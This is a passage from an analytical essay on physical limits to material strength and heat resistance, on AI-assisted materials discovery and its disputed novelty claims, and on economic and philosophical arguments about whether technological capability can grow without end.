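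A formula also leaves the arrangement of the atoms open. If two kinds of atom share a repeating pattern of 64 sites equally, there are

$$\binom{64}{32} \approx 1.8\times10^{18}$$

ways to place them, though symmetry makes many of these identical.

Most formulas do not correspond to a stable compound. *Data-driven relationship of atomic structure and physical properties* (2021) gives an average of 3.9 known substances for each three-element combination and about two for each more complex one. If the unexplored combinations are similar, there are roughly 600,000 three-element compounds and 8 million four-element ones. That is still about 80 times as many as chemists have recorded.

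For strength, the promising part of this space is much smaller, because strong bonds need small atoms with several bonding electrons. The best candidates are beryllium, boron, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and silicon. There are only 57 ways to combine two or more of these six elements, and chemists have worked on many of them for decades.

### Are the best materials simple?

Drexler guessed that the best arrangements for strength and heat resistance would be simple and regular. Allahyari and Oganov's search for hard materials seems to support this. Their program calculated the hardness and stability of a set of candidates, kept the best, and combined and altered them to produce the next set. After 20 rounds, it had examined 600 of the 2,775 systems that 74 elements can form alone or in pairs. The calculated hardness was 92.7 GPa for ordinary diamond and 93.6 GPa for hexagonal diamond, compared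 with 63.4 GPa for cubic boron nitride.

But the program considered at most two elements and 12 atoms in the repeating unit, so it could hardly have found a complicated material, even if one were the best. It also estimated hardness from stiffness, which may be why it calculated an advantage of only 1% for hexagonal diamond, far below the earlier prediction of 58%.

Song, Pang and Cheng (2026) searched more widely among complicated materials in *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database*. They merged 55 databases into a collection of 14.6 million crystals, more than a quarter of which contain four or five elements. They then trained a model to predict the bulk modulus and used it to rank the 13.5 million crystals that had no recorded value. Of the top 100, 55 passed a check for stability and a modulus of at least 250 GPa, and 44 of those were pure carbon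 in various stackings. Quantum-mechanical calculations confirmed values up to 440 GPa, slightly below diamond's.

This is good evidence for Drexler's guess about stiffness, though a model trained on known materials could underrate a very unusual one. The model's average error was about 15 GPa on a random sample of crystals without recorded values.

Adding more metals does not seem to improve heat resistance either. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning potential-driven prediction of high-entropy ceramics with ultra-high melting points*, estimated the melting points of 32,563 diborides (compounds with two boron atoms for each metal atom) that contained four to nine metals. The highest estimate was 3,688 K, compared with 3,800 K for plain hafnium diboride. The model's typical error is about 100 degrees, so a mixture might match the plain compound, but none was clearly better.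 Mixing the metals adds disorder to the crystal, but the liquid is just as mixed, so the crystal probably gains little stability relative to the liquid.

Hardness shows a similar pattern. *Synthesizability, hardness, and stacking order in multicomponent transition metal carbides* (2026) screened carbides with up to nine metals. Among those with the crystal structure of table salt that chemists should be able to make, the hardest exceeded 25 GPa, roughly a quarter of diamond's hardness.

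Hong and van de Walle found that missing atoms do help a material resist heat. In the best carbonitride that Wang and colleagues simulated, carbon fills about 64% of the sites available to carbon and nitrogen, nitrogen fills 27%, and 9% are empty. Hafnium nitride melts about 450 degrees below the best hafnium carbide in the same simulations, so averaging their melting points would have given the wrong answer for the carbonitride. The compound that reached 4,431 K in the later simulation by Dai and colleagues also mixes carbon, nitrogen and empty sites.

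The best refractory solid is therefore probably irregular, which counts against Drexler's guess. However, adding nitrogen raised the melting point by only about 2% in Wang's simulations.

### What repeated search yields

Suppose that every new material gets a random score between 0 and 1, where 1 is the physical limit and all scores are equally likely. The chance that $N$ materials all score below $x$ is $x^N$, so the expected score of the best one is

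$$\int_0^1 (1-x^N)\,dx = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

If each material tried gets an independent random score, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best score averages 0.5 after one try, 0.9 after nine and 0.99 after 99. After $N$ tries, the next one sets a record with probability $1/(N+1)$, and a new record beats the old one by $1/(N+2)$ on average. After 99 tries, one more raises the best score by only about 0.0001 on average.

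Excellent materials are surely rarer than that. Suppose instead that the share of candidates within a distance $d$ of the limit is $d^k$, where a larger $k$ makes them rarer. The expected gap between the best material and the limit is then about

$$\frac{\Gamma(1+1/k)}{N^{1/k}}$$

where the numerator is close to 1. The table compares equally likely scores with a $k$ of 5, which is only an illustrative choice.

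| Materials tried | Best score, all scores equally likely | Best score, $k$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.77 |
| 100,000 | 0.99999 | 0.91 |
| 10 million | 0.9999999 | 0.96 |

If the 100,000 recorded crystals were a random sample of about 8 million, there would be about a 99% chance that the best of the 8 million is still undiscovered. With a $k$ of 5, finding it would raise the best known score by only about 6%. The real gain for strength is probably smaller, because chemists did not choose crystals at random and tried the light elements early.

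An important weakness of the model, which some economists also apply to inventions in general, is its assumption that every try comes from the same distribution. The copper oxide superconductors broke that assumption because they work by a different mechanism. A long run without records may therefore mean that the limit is near, or that everyone is looking at the same kind of material.

Searchers can also do much better than chance. Wang's team had millions of possible compositions to choose from. Their program fitted a curve to the melting points it had already simulated, then tried the composition with the highest value of

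$$\mu + 2.5\,s$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted melting point and $s$ its uncertainty. This favours compositions that look good and those the program knows little about. The best melting point rose by about 60 degrees within 30 steps, and the team stopped once 50 steps had passed without an improvement. The worst composition it tried melted at 3,908 K, only 328 degrees below the best.

### How computers search

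Most searches rely on density functional theory, a way of calculating a crystal's energy from how densely its electrons fill each part of space. To judge whether a compound is stable, a program compares the compound's energy with that of every mixture of other compounds that contains the same atoms. If no mixture has less energy, the compound should not break down into any of them.

The calculations are slow, and the computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms. They are also not very precise. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, put the typical error at hundredths of an electronvolt per atom, about as large as the margin by which most compounds count as stable.

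Machine-learned force models are much faster. They learn from quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the forces between atoms. Wang's team trained four versions together and ran new quantum calculations wherever their predictions disagreed. The finished model's energy predictions were typically within 0.004 eV per atom of the quantum results. It could simulate a box of about 2,000 atoms, half solid and half liquid, to find the temperature at which neither half grows.

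Pires's group has used models of this kind to collect more than 400 million candidate structures in a database called Alexandria, which lists 193,416 compounds as stable. Google DeepMind's GNoME, a similar effort from 2023, predicted 2.2 million new crystals and rated about 380,000 of them stable, according to a Chinese-language news report, Ji Wenchao's *Will AI Replace Scientists in the Search for New Materials?* (2026).

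Generative models can generate crystal structures directly. Microsoft's *MatterGen* (2023) starts with randomly placed atoms and adjusts them step by step until they form a plausible crystal. Users can specify a property they want the crystal to have. In a test on 27 combinations of elements, it produced a higher share of new, stable crystals than random search or swapping elements in known crystals.

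Song's team compared this approach with searching a database. They used MatterGen to generate crystals with a target bulk modulus of 400 GPa. All 98 that they checked with quantum calculations were stable and exceeded 250 GPa, compared with 55 of 94 from the database. But MatterGen's stiffest crystal reached only 401 GPa, and all 98 contained osmium, a metal already known for its stiffness. This suggests that such models find good materials more easily than record-breaking ones, though it doesn't rule out their beating diamond, because the 400 GPa target may have held the results down.

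### How many predictions are real and new

Other researchers' checks make GNoME's total look less impressive. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's crystals were new, credible and useful all at once. Song's team found that 91% of the crystals had formulas missing from its merged database, but only 45% still counted as new when the team also excluded any crystal with the same ratio of atoms and the same symmetry as a known one. This second test is very strict, because two quite different materials can share both the ratio and the symmetry.

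MatterGen's makers synthesised a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen to demonstrate the model, but Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that chemists had already made a disordered form of it in 1971. Song and colleagues add that the known form was in MatterGen's training data.

A similar dispute arose over A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its robots mix powders, heat them and examine the product with X-rays, and its software suggests another recipe if the first one fails. In 2023 its builders reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known materials in which two elements share sites at random, whereas the predictions had put each element in its own sites.

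A-Lab's builders published a correction on 19 January 2026, according to *Generating is not discovering* (2026). They lowered the count to 36 successes out of 57 targets and explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction software. They also counted partly disordered versions as successes. The experiment is good evidence that robots can make inorganic compounds without help, but weak evidence that they discovered new ones.

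Disorder causes so much trouble because the databases describe crystals at absolute zero, while chemists make them in furnaces. If two elements share half of a crystal's sites evenly, the disorder lowers its free energy by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}kT\ln 2 \approx 0.038\ \text{eV per atom}$$

at 1,000 °C. That is as large as the predicted margin of stability for many compounds.

Di Gianluca's group tested 34 predictions by melting the elements together in an electric arc. Only eight formed an ordered compound in the predicted structure or a close alternative, and three of those were wholly new. Ten came out disordered, and 11 separated into other materials. Of the 31 compounds listed in more than one database, 14 were rated stable in one and unstable in another.

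Three checks would have sorted the predictions well: a low estimated chance of disorder, a negative energy margin in one particular database, and no vibration that would make the crystal collapse. Eight of the 11 compounds that passed all three formed, and none of the other 23 did. The group found this pattern after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new compounds. Chemical knowledge helps too. An earlier team that kept to one well-understood family made 15 of the 16 compounds it tried.

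### Results in 2026

The year's most useful gains in strength and heat resistance came from better processing. Xinhua's *Scientists create "super alloy" that rewrites century of alloy design* (2026) reports an alloy of five metals that withstands more than 2 GPa of compression before it deforms permanently. Slower heating at lower temperatures made it twice as strong as the same alloy produced in the usual way.

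A team in Xi'an, China, strengthened tantalum by controlling the size and position of tiny oxide particles inside it, according to Xu Zuhua's *Chinese Team Offers New Approach to Ultra-High-Temperature Alloys* (2026), a news report in Chinese. The new alloy withstands a stress of 0.2 GPa at 2,000 °C, twice as much as older tantalum alloys. At 0.1 GPa, it can work at up to 2,400 °C, about 500 degrees hotter than they can. That 500-degree gain is much larger than any increase in the record melting point since 1930.

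*Nanotwin Engineering Helps Ultrahard Ceramic Deform Without Catastrophic Failure* (Osama, November 2026) describes tantalum nitride full of mirror-image layers a few nanometres thick. Microscopic pillars of it shortened by about 60% under pressure without shattering, despite a hardness of about 43 GPa.

Clever arrangements matter a great deal in materials like these, which start far below the ceiling. Drexler's claim holds only for the ceiling itself. Neither these materials nor any compound proposed by AI has set a record for strength or melting point. The higher melting point reported for tantalum carbide in April came from remeasuring an old material. According to Ji, the physicist Konstantin Novoselov, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on graphene, said in late 2026 that he had seen no major breakthrough from AI in materials discovery in five or six years.

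### The slowest step

Pires and colleagues argue that the slow step is now deciding which candidates are real and how to make them, rather than listing them. They gave a language model access to Alexandria and asked it for a new solar-cell material. It chose one and planned its synthesis in 4 minutes and 20 seconds, after rejecting another because the reaction would release too little energy to produce an ordered crystal. Nobody has yet tested the plan in a laboratory.

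Making every promising compound once would be a large but possible job. At A-Lab's rate of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 160 years to try all 193,416 stable compounds in Alexandria, and a hundred laboratories would need less than two years. But *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) notes that robotic laboratories are still hard to scale up for high-temperature synthesis, which refractory materials require. Measuring melting points above 4,000 K is also slow and uncertain, even for experts.

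For strength, the slowest step is making large pieces without flaws, and finding more compounds would not help with that. Carbyne is the most extreme case. According to *New static structures in the strained carbon and boron chains* (2019), chemists have made a chain of about 6,000 carbon atoms, but only inside a nanotube. A chain of that size would be less than a thousandth of a millimetre long.

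Getting a new material from the laboratory into use typically takes 10 to 20 years, according to Zhang Zengzhi of the Chinese Materials Research Society, whom Ji quotes. An American programme set out in 2011 to cut that time by more than half, and a Chinese one later adopted a similar goal, but Zhang says that neither the time nor the cost has generally halved. Jeffrey Snyder of Northwestern University is more hopeful, and thinks an alloy that once took 20 years to develop might now take six months to three years. Such a speedup seems plausible for alloys that existing furnaces can make, but much less so for a flawless carbon cable, which would also need a new manufacturing process.

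## Whether capability as a whole stops growing

Strength is a single number, so engineers can tell when it has stopped rising. Capability covers everything people can do with their machines, and it might keep growing long after strength and heat resistance reach their limits. Drexler expected abilities to cease growing in "ever more areas of technology", but not in art or mathematics. Other writers disagree about which abilities will stop growing.

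### An end to hardware progress

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A possible technology is one consistent with physical law and the available materials. Bostrom calls the state of having all these capabilities technological maturity.

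The conjecture is about where technology ends up, whatever route it takes. If governments fund one field and neglect another, the neglected capabilities arrive later, perhaps because better instruments have made them so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. To foresee some future capabilities, Bostrom recommends what Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses established physical laws and computer simulation to work out the properties of things nobody can yet build. The calculated strength of carbyne is a good example.

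Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it, or people might never develop something they could have developed. A flawless carbon cable 100,000 kilometres long could be an example of either. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* drops the words "important basic" and applies the conjecture to all capabilities that physics allows. That version is much harder to defend, because there are too many possible capabilities for anyone to attempt them all.

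If the list of important basic capabilities is finite, completing it would end growth of that kind. The philosopher Vinding describes such an outcome in *What might we infer about optimized futures?* as an optimized future, where nobody can make further practical improvements to key technologies such as computing power, data storage, materials and speed of travel. He thinks the chance of this is perhaps more than 10%. He points out that people have always wanted faster computers and cheaper energy, and that these everyday wants have driven progress without any overall plan.

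Vinding considers the objection that physicists may discover possibilities far beyond those they know of now. He replies that people would eventually use those up too, so the limits would be further away but would still exist. His reply is convincing unless each discovery leads to another without end. Nobody can rule that out, but there is no evidence for it.

He expects civilizations with fixed hardware to differ in how much of space they occupy, what they know, which algorithms they run, and what they value. He compares them to people who all own the same perfect phone but run different software. He suggests that if technology will reach the same endpoint anyway, improving values and institutions may do more lasting good than speeding it up.

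### How soon the limits could arrive

At current rates of growth, Vinding thinks computing hardware could reach its limit in perhaps 250 years at most. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who published an upper bound in 2000. A computer with energy $E$ can perform at most

$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

elementary operations per second. If the entire mass of a one-kilogram computer counts as energy, that is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰. A laptop in 2000 managed very roughly 10¹⁰, and the gap between them is 135 doublings, or 250 years at one doubling every 22 months.

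A computer that used all its mass this way would be a fireball. A computer that had to stay solid could hardly use more energy than its chemical bonds hold, about 60 million joules per kilogram for carbon. The limit would then be about 4 × 10⁴¹ operations per second, and computers would reach it about 55 years sooner.

The same arithmetic works for strength. Good carbon fibre now has a strength of about 7 GPa. If usable materials improve by 2% a year, the time they take to reach a limit $S$, in gigapascals, is

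$$t = \frac{\ln(S/7)}{\ln 1.02}$$

For graphene's strength of 130 GPa, this is about 150 years. The table also gives the time for higher limits and for growth a tenth as fast.

| Limit | Strength (GPa) | Years at 2% a year | Years at 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphene, as measured | 130 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Twice graphene | 260 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Rough estimate from the scale of hydrogen's bond | 1,500 | 270 | 2,700 |
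| Brown's bound, at the density of graphite | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1,200 | 12,000 |

The highest limit in the table is more than a billion times the lowest, but at 2% growth a year it takes only eight times as long to reach. The growth rate therefore matters more than the exact limit for estimating when growth in strength will end. Growth would probably slow near the limit, so these times are closer to minimums than to forecasts.

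The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias. He accepts Drexler's physics and agrees that the limits on what people can produce are many orders of magnitude beyond present capacities. But we can infer little from the physics about how fast anyone will get there. Under the same limits, growth might continue at today's rate for a few centuries and then stop, or it might fall to a tenth of that rate and continue for millennia, with most people living at subsistence level.

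Twenty-seven years after *Engines of Creation*, Hanson guessed that technology had come 10 to 30% of the way to Drexler's full molecular manufacturing and had one to three centuries to go. At a constant pace, those percentages imply about 60 to 240 more years, so his stated range is slightly longer than they suggest. A reader commented that the estimate assumes human minds do the work and could be much too long if machine intelligence contributes. Hanson complained that Drexler argued carefully that such manufacturing is possible but gave no comparable argument that it would arrive suddenly.

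### Deutsch's case for unlimited progress

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, holds that progress need never end. His main argument concerns every change that anyone could imagine making to a physical object. In a passage that in/congruent's *Travelling at the speed of light* (2023) quotes from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he says that each such change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. He calls this the "momentous dichotomy" and argues for it in roughly these steps:

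1. Suppose there were a change that technology could never bring about, whatever anyone knew.
2. This permanent failure would be a regularity in nature, and people could test it.
3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation, so this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one.
4. The change would therefore be one that the laws of nature forbid.

*Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) defines a task as possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it. A task can therefore be possible even if nobody has the knowledge or wealth to perform it.

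All of this is compatible with a limit on strength. If no chemical bond can hold a solid together at 1,000 GPa, the laws of nature forbid such a solid, just as they forbid signals faster than light. Deutsch complains that disputes over what is possible, including one about Drexler's assemblers, have rested more on intuition than on fundamental theory. Calculations of ideal strength mostly avoid this problem because they start from quantum mechanics.

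In the interview *Surviving the Cosmos*, Harris (2016) asked Deutsch whether the dichotomy was merely a clever tautology. He imagined two surgeons on an island where everything is as soft as soft cheese. They know how to operate on a friend with appendicitis but have nothing to make a scalpel from. Deutsch agreed that there might be no knowledge that could save the patient on such an island. He counted this as a restriction that the laws of nature impose on people in that place with those resources.

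That answer makes the dichotomy harder to refute but less informative, because any permanent obstacle now counts as something the laws forbid. Deutsch also said that his argument, unlike a tautology, explains something. If it were wrong, he said, the world would contain regularities without explanations. He admitted that he could not prove it. The principle is reasonable, but it does not establish how much the laws of nature permit.

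It also doesn't guarantee that people can find the knowledge they need. Suppose the best design for a machine depends on 1,000 yes-or-no choices, which interact so intricately that people can find it only by trying every combination. The answer would fit on a single sheet of paper, but there are about 10³⁰¹ combinations, and a computer that had tested 10⁵⁰ of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10⁶⁸. The machine would be achievable in Deutsch's sense, but it would be a counterexample to Bostrom's conjecture if it offered an important capability.

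More knowledge can even shrink the list of things that seem possible. For example, Einstein showed that nobody can catch up with a ray of light. Drexler credits the software engineer Mark S. Miller with observing that people who confuse science with technology expect every discovery to bring new know-how.

Deutsch's belief in endless progress depends more on changing goals than on the dichotomy. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that no utopia is possible, because people's values and objectives can improve indefinitely. He expects that there will always be new problems, but that none will be an impassable barrier. The Marginalian's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) quotes his introduction, which rejects the idea that progress must end in catastrophe or in "some sort of completion".

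Drexler's limits apply to a chosen scale, such as strength. Deutsch expects people to keep choosing new scales, so the two views are compatible. A civilization could have made its last improvement to cable strength a million years ago and still be solving problems that nobody today has thought of.

Deutsch's definition of wealth shows how capability could grow in this way. He proposes that an entity's wealth is the set of changes it could make to the world without first creating new knowledge. By this definition, a country that already makes the best possible cable becomes wealthier when it learns to make a new medicine. He also conjectures that a universal constructor is possible, a machine programmable to perform any possible task. Once such machines existed, wealth would consist almost entirely of knowledge.

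### Growth from combining ideas

Economists have asked whether new ideas can keep raising productivity forever. Many new ideas are combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. The economist Paul Romer pointed out that the ingredients of a children's chemistry set can be combined in more ways than there are atoms in the universe. When he presented calculations like this at a seminar, his colleague George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream, meaning possible but not worth making.

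Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) models economic growth as the result of combining existing ideas into new ones. In the model, the number of combinations grows so fast that possible ideas never run short, so growth depends on how many of them people can test and turn into something useful. But a huge supply of ideas does not guarantee growth, because even the good ones may be hardly better than those already in use.

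Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, brings in quality by treating each idea as a recipe with a random productivity. People use only the best recipe they have found, an approach he takes from Samuel Kortum. Let $K$ be the number of recipes they have tried, $Z_K$ the productivity of the best, and $\bar F(x)$ the chance that a new recipe is better than $x$. Jones proves that as $K$ grows, the product

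$$K\,\bar F(Z_K)$$

settles into a fixed random pattern with an average of 1. As in the search for materials, the chance of a new record therefore falls roughly as $1/K$. This holds for any distribution, but the shape of the distribution determines how much better the new best recipe is likely to be.

In Kortum's version, very good ideas are fairly common. The chance that a recipe's productivity exceeds $x$ falls as the power law $x^{-\beta}$, so the productivity of the best recipe grows in proportion to $K^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 3, a thousand times as many recipes make the best one ten times as good. Productivity can then grow exponentially as long as the number of recipes does.

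Very good ideas are much rarer if the chance of beating $x$ falls exponentially, as $e^{-\theta x}$. The best productivity is then about $\ln K/\theta$, so each thousandfold increase in recipes adds only the same fixed amount. Jones shows that combinations can make up for this. With $N$ ingredients, each of which a recipe can include or leave out, there are $2^N$ recipes, and

$$Z_K \approx \frac{\ln 2^N}{\theta} = \frac{N\ln 2}{\theta}$$

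If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does productivity.

The result is very different if quality has a firm upper limit. In the earlier model of materials search, where the limit was 1, the gap between the best candidate and the limit was about $1/K^{1/k}$ after $K$ tries, and $k$ was larger if excellent candidates were rarer. If $k$ is 10 and combinations supply $2^N$ recipes, the gap is typically about $2^{-N/10}$. The table compares this with the exponential case for $\theta = 1$.

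| Ingredients | Recipes | Best recipe, no limit | Best recipe, limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1 million | 14 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 28 | 0.94 |
| 80 | 10²⁴ | 55 | 0.996 |

Doubling the ingredients doubles the best result if there is no limit, but if there is one, each doubling squares the remaining gap between the best result and the limit, so a gap of a half shrinks to a quarter and then to a sixteenth. In that case, faster research makes growth end sooner and can't prevent it from ending.

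Jones's model predicts a rising flow of valuable ideas, while Kortum's predicts a constant one. Jones supports his model with evidence that the number of patents and academic papers published each year has risen substantially. This evidence helps compare the two models, but it can't show whether the quality of ideas has a limit. When people test random ideas one after another, the expected number of record-breaking ideas depends on how many they test, not on how quality is distributed. The flow of records would rise in the same way even if each new record were closer to a ceiling.

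Drexler's argument that atoms have only finitely many arrangements implies a ceiling, at least for a fixed amount of matter. The distributions in these models can't go on forever, though they might hold for a very long time. The models also need a growing supply of research. In Jones's version, the number of ingredients grows exponentially because the number of researchers does. If a constant number of researchers added a constant number of ingredients each year, productivity would rise in a straight line. An annual growth rate of 2% would fall to 1% after 50 years and 0.2% after 450, even without a ceiling.

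### When one input stops improving

Most capabilities depend on several things at once, and only some of them may have reached a limit. Let $X$ be an input that can't improve any further, such as the strength of a cable, and $Z$ one that keeps growing. Economists often combine two inputs like this:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 X^r + \tfrac12 Z^r\right)^{1/r}$$

Here $Y$ is the capability, and $r$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When $r$ is negative, the inputs are complements, so each is of little use without the other. A more powerful motor, for example, doesn't help a crane whose cable is about to snap. When $r$ is positive, the inputs are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. A rocket with more stages can reach orbit with weaker tanks.

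In the table, $X$ stays at 1 while $Z$ grows by 2% a year. In the middle case, $r$ is zero and the formula becomes $\sqrt{XZ}$.

| Years | Growing input $Z$ | Complements ($r=-1$) | Middle case ($r=0$) | Substitutes ($r=\tfrac12$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 116 | 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 233 | 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 465 | 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

With complements, capability never exceeds 2, however much $Z$ grows. That ceiling is proportional to $X$, so a material twice as strong would double it. With substitutes, capability grows without limit, and its growth rate approaches that of $Z$. A limit on one property therefore stops a capability from growing only if nothing else can substitute for that property.

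The physicist Thomas Murphy believes the whole economy resembles the case of complements. In *Limits to economic growth*, he imagines that the supply of food, energy and materials stops growing when it makes up half of economic activity. If the economy still grows tenfold every century, their share falls to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. He finds it ludicrous that things nobody can live without should become almost free. If their share never falls below a quarter, a figure he admits is arbitrary, the economy can only double before it stops growing, which takes about 30 years at that rate.

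Murphy argues that the price of food can't fall to nothing because supply is limited and people have to eat. But even if a year's food always costs the same, its share of income falls tenfold when incomes rise tenfold. To stop growth, the price would have to rise along with incomes, as it does with complements. Murphy assumes this case without showing that it applies. In the example, if buyers pay for each input according to what it adds, the capped input takes 99% of the spending by the time $Z$ reaches 100 if the inputs are complements, but only 9% if they are substitutes.

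The history of food doesn't settle the matter. People in rich countries now spend a much smaller share of their income on food than they did two centuries ago, but food production was growing throughout that time. Nobody has yet seen what happens to prices in a world economy whose physical inputs have permanently stopped growing.

### Changes of working principle

Sometimes people get past a limit by adopting a different working principle. Candles and gas lamps had nearly stopped improving when electric bulbs replaced them, and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) have since replaced the bulbs. Forecasters describe this sequence with an envelope curve, a smooth line drawn over the tops of the curves for the separate technologies. Each technology levels off at its own limit, but the envelope keeps rising as long as people keep finding better principles. If they find one every century, each with ten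 times the limit of the last, the envelope rises by 2.3% a year.

Lighting has followed roughly this path. Murphy's chart, which begins with candles, shows the light produced per watt rising about tenfold per century. LEDs are about ten times as efficient as old-fashioned bulbs and reach about a third of the theoretical maximum for white light. At the historical rate, lamps would reach that maximum in about 48 years. A new technology can get past a limit only if the limit was specific to the old one, and this limit applies to every kind of lamp because it depends on the conservation of energy and the sensitivity of the human eye.

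The American physicist and economist Robert Ayres was an early defender of forecasting with envelope curves, but in *Turning point* (Ayres, 2006) he explains why he no longer took exponential growth for granted. His main evidence was how efficiently the United States turned fuel into useful work. The largest gains, especially in power stations and engines, had come before 1970, and he expected gains to keep slowing without a major scientific breakthrough. He also warned that US economic growth could soon end. Twenty years later it has not, so either efficiency matters less to growth than he believed or something else has made up for it.

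Changing the goal can get around a limit even when a new principle can't. For example, someone who needs to find their way at night, but not to light the whole street, can use a night-vision camera that works by starlight. The limit on lamps still holds, but it no longer restricts what that person can do.

### Better designs and more resources

Better software can also raise capability without better hardware. Sorting a billion records by repeatedly looking for the smallest one left takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. A good method takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ on the same computer, or some 17 million times fewer.

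But sorting has a limit too. Any method that compares pairs of records needs at least about 2.8 × 10¹⁰ comparisons to sort them reliably, because it has to distinguish between all the orders in which the records might start. The good method is already within a few per cent of this. Vinding thinks algorithms in general might also end up close to a narrow range of best designs. For complicated tasks, though, programmers rarely know how far they are from the best method, and they could keep searching for it long after hardware had stopped improving.

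Quantity has more room to grow, but it cannot grow exponentially forever. The world uses about 18 trillion watts of power. Murphy calculates that if this rose tenfold every century, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 400 years, the Sun's total output in 1,300, and the output of every star in the Milky Way in 2,400. The last is impossible, since light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Waste heat would be a problem much earlier, because at that rate of growth the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy uses these figures to show that endless growth at this rate is absurd, not to forecast it.

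Leaving the Earth allows growth for much longer, at a falling rate. If the resources within reach grow with the cube of time, the most that Drexler thought possible, their growth rate after $t$ years is

$$\frac{3}{t}$$

per year. That is 2% after 150 years, 0.3% after 1,000 and 0.003% after 100,000. The total would still be growing, and each century would add more than the one before, but in percentage terms growth would be slower than anything in modern economic history. It would not continue forever either. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and galaxies now more than roughly 16 billion light-years away are already out of reach.

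### Whether novelty can run out

Even with a fixed supply of matter, people could go on inventing new goals and new things to make. In discussing whether history moves in cycles, Bostrom mentions the general objection that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually settle into one of them or start repeating itself. By this argument, a civilization with fixed resources could not keep producing new things forever.

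In practice that limit hardly matters. A memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, and a machine that ran through 10⁵⁰ of them every second would need more than 10²² times the present age of the universe to finish. But most of those states would be worthless. Valuable novelty might run out much sooner, and nobody knows how to count it.

Mathematics gives some support to Deutsch. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of rules for proving theorems about whole numbers is consistent, and a machine could check the proofs, then the rules cannot prove every true statement about whole numbers. Mathematicians will therefore never have a final set of rules from which all such statements follow. But a new theorem may not let anyone do anything new, so endless growth in knowledge does not by itself mean endless growth in capability.

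### What each side would have to show

To show that limits on materials will stop capability from growing, someone would need a fixed measure of capability. They would also have to show that it depends on a limited property that has no substitute, or that every possible substitute is limited too. This can be done for a single task, such as hanging a cable from geostationary orbit, which depends on specific strength whatever else improves. But a rocket can reach the same orbit without a cable, so a limit on one machine rarely determines what people can do.

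Nobody has managed to measure capability as a whole. Economic output is the usual candidate for a measure, but economists calculate it using prices, which change with what people want. A new product can raise measured output even if every physical property has stopped improving.

Endless growth on a fixed scale is harder to defend. A fixed supply of matter and energy can be arranged in only a finite number of ways, so some result must be the best. Anyone who expects endless growth would need to show that the supply can grow forever, which present evidence about the expansion of the universe counts against. Deutsch can avoid this by defining progress as solving new problems, but he would then have to explain why a civilization that keeps changing its problems is becoming more capable and not just different. His definition of wealth as the set of physical transformations a civilization can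 cause is a start, because a set that gains new members without losing old ones has grown. With fixed resources, though, a civilization would eventually have to erase some old knowledge to store new knowledge.

Vinding and Bostrom would have to show that the important capabilities form a list that people can complete. It would support their case if one technology after another levelled off close to a calculated limit, as lighting is beginning to do and single sheets of graphene already have. If fields instead levelled off far below their limits for centuries despite continued effort, because the best designs were too hard to find, that would be evidence against it.
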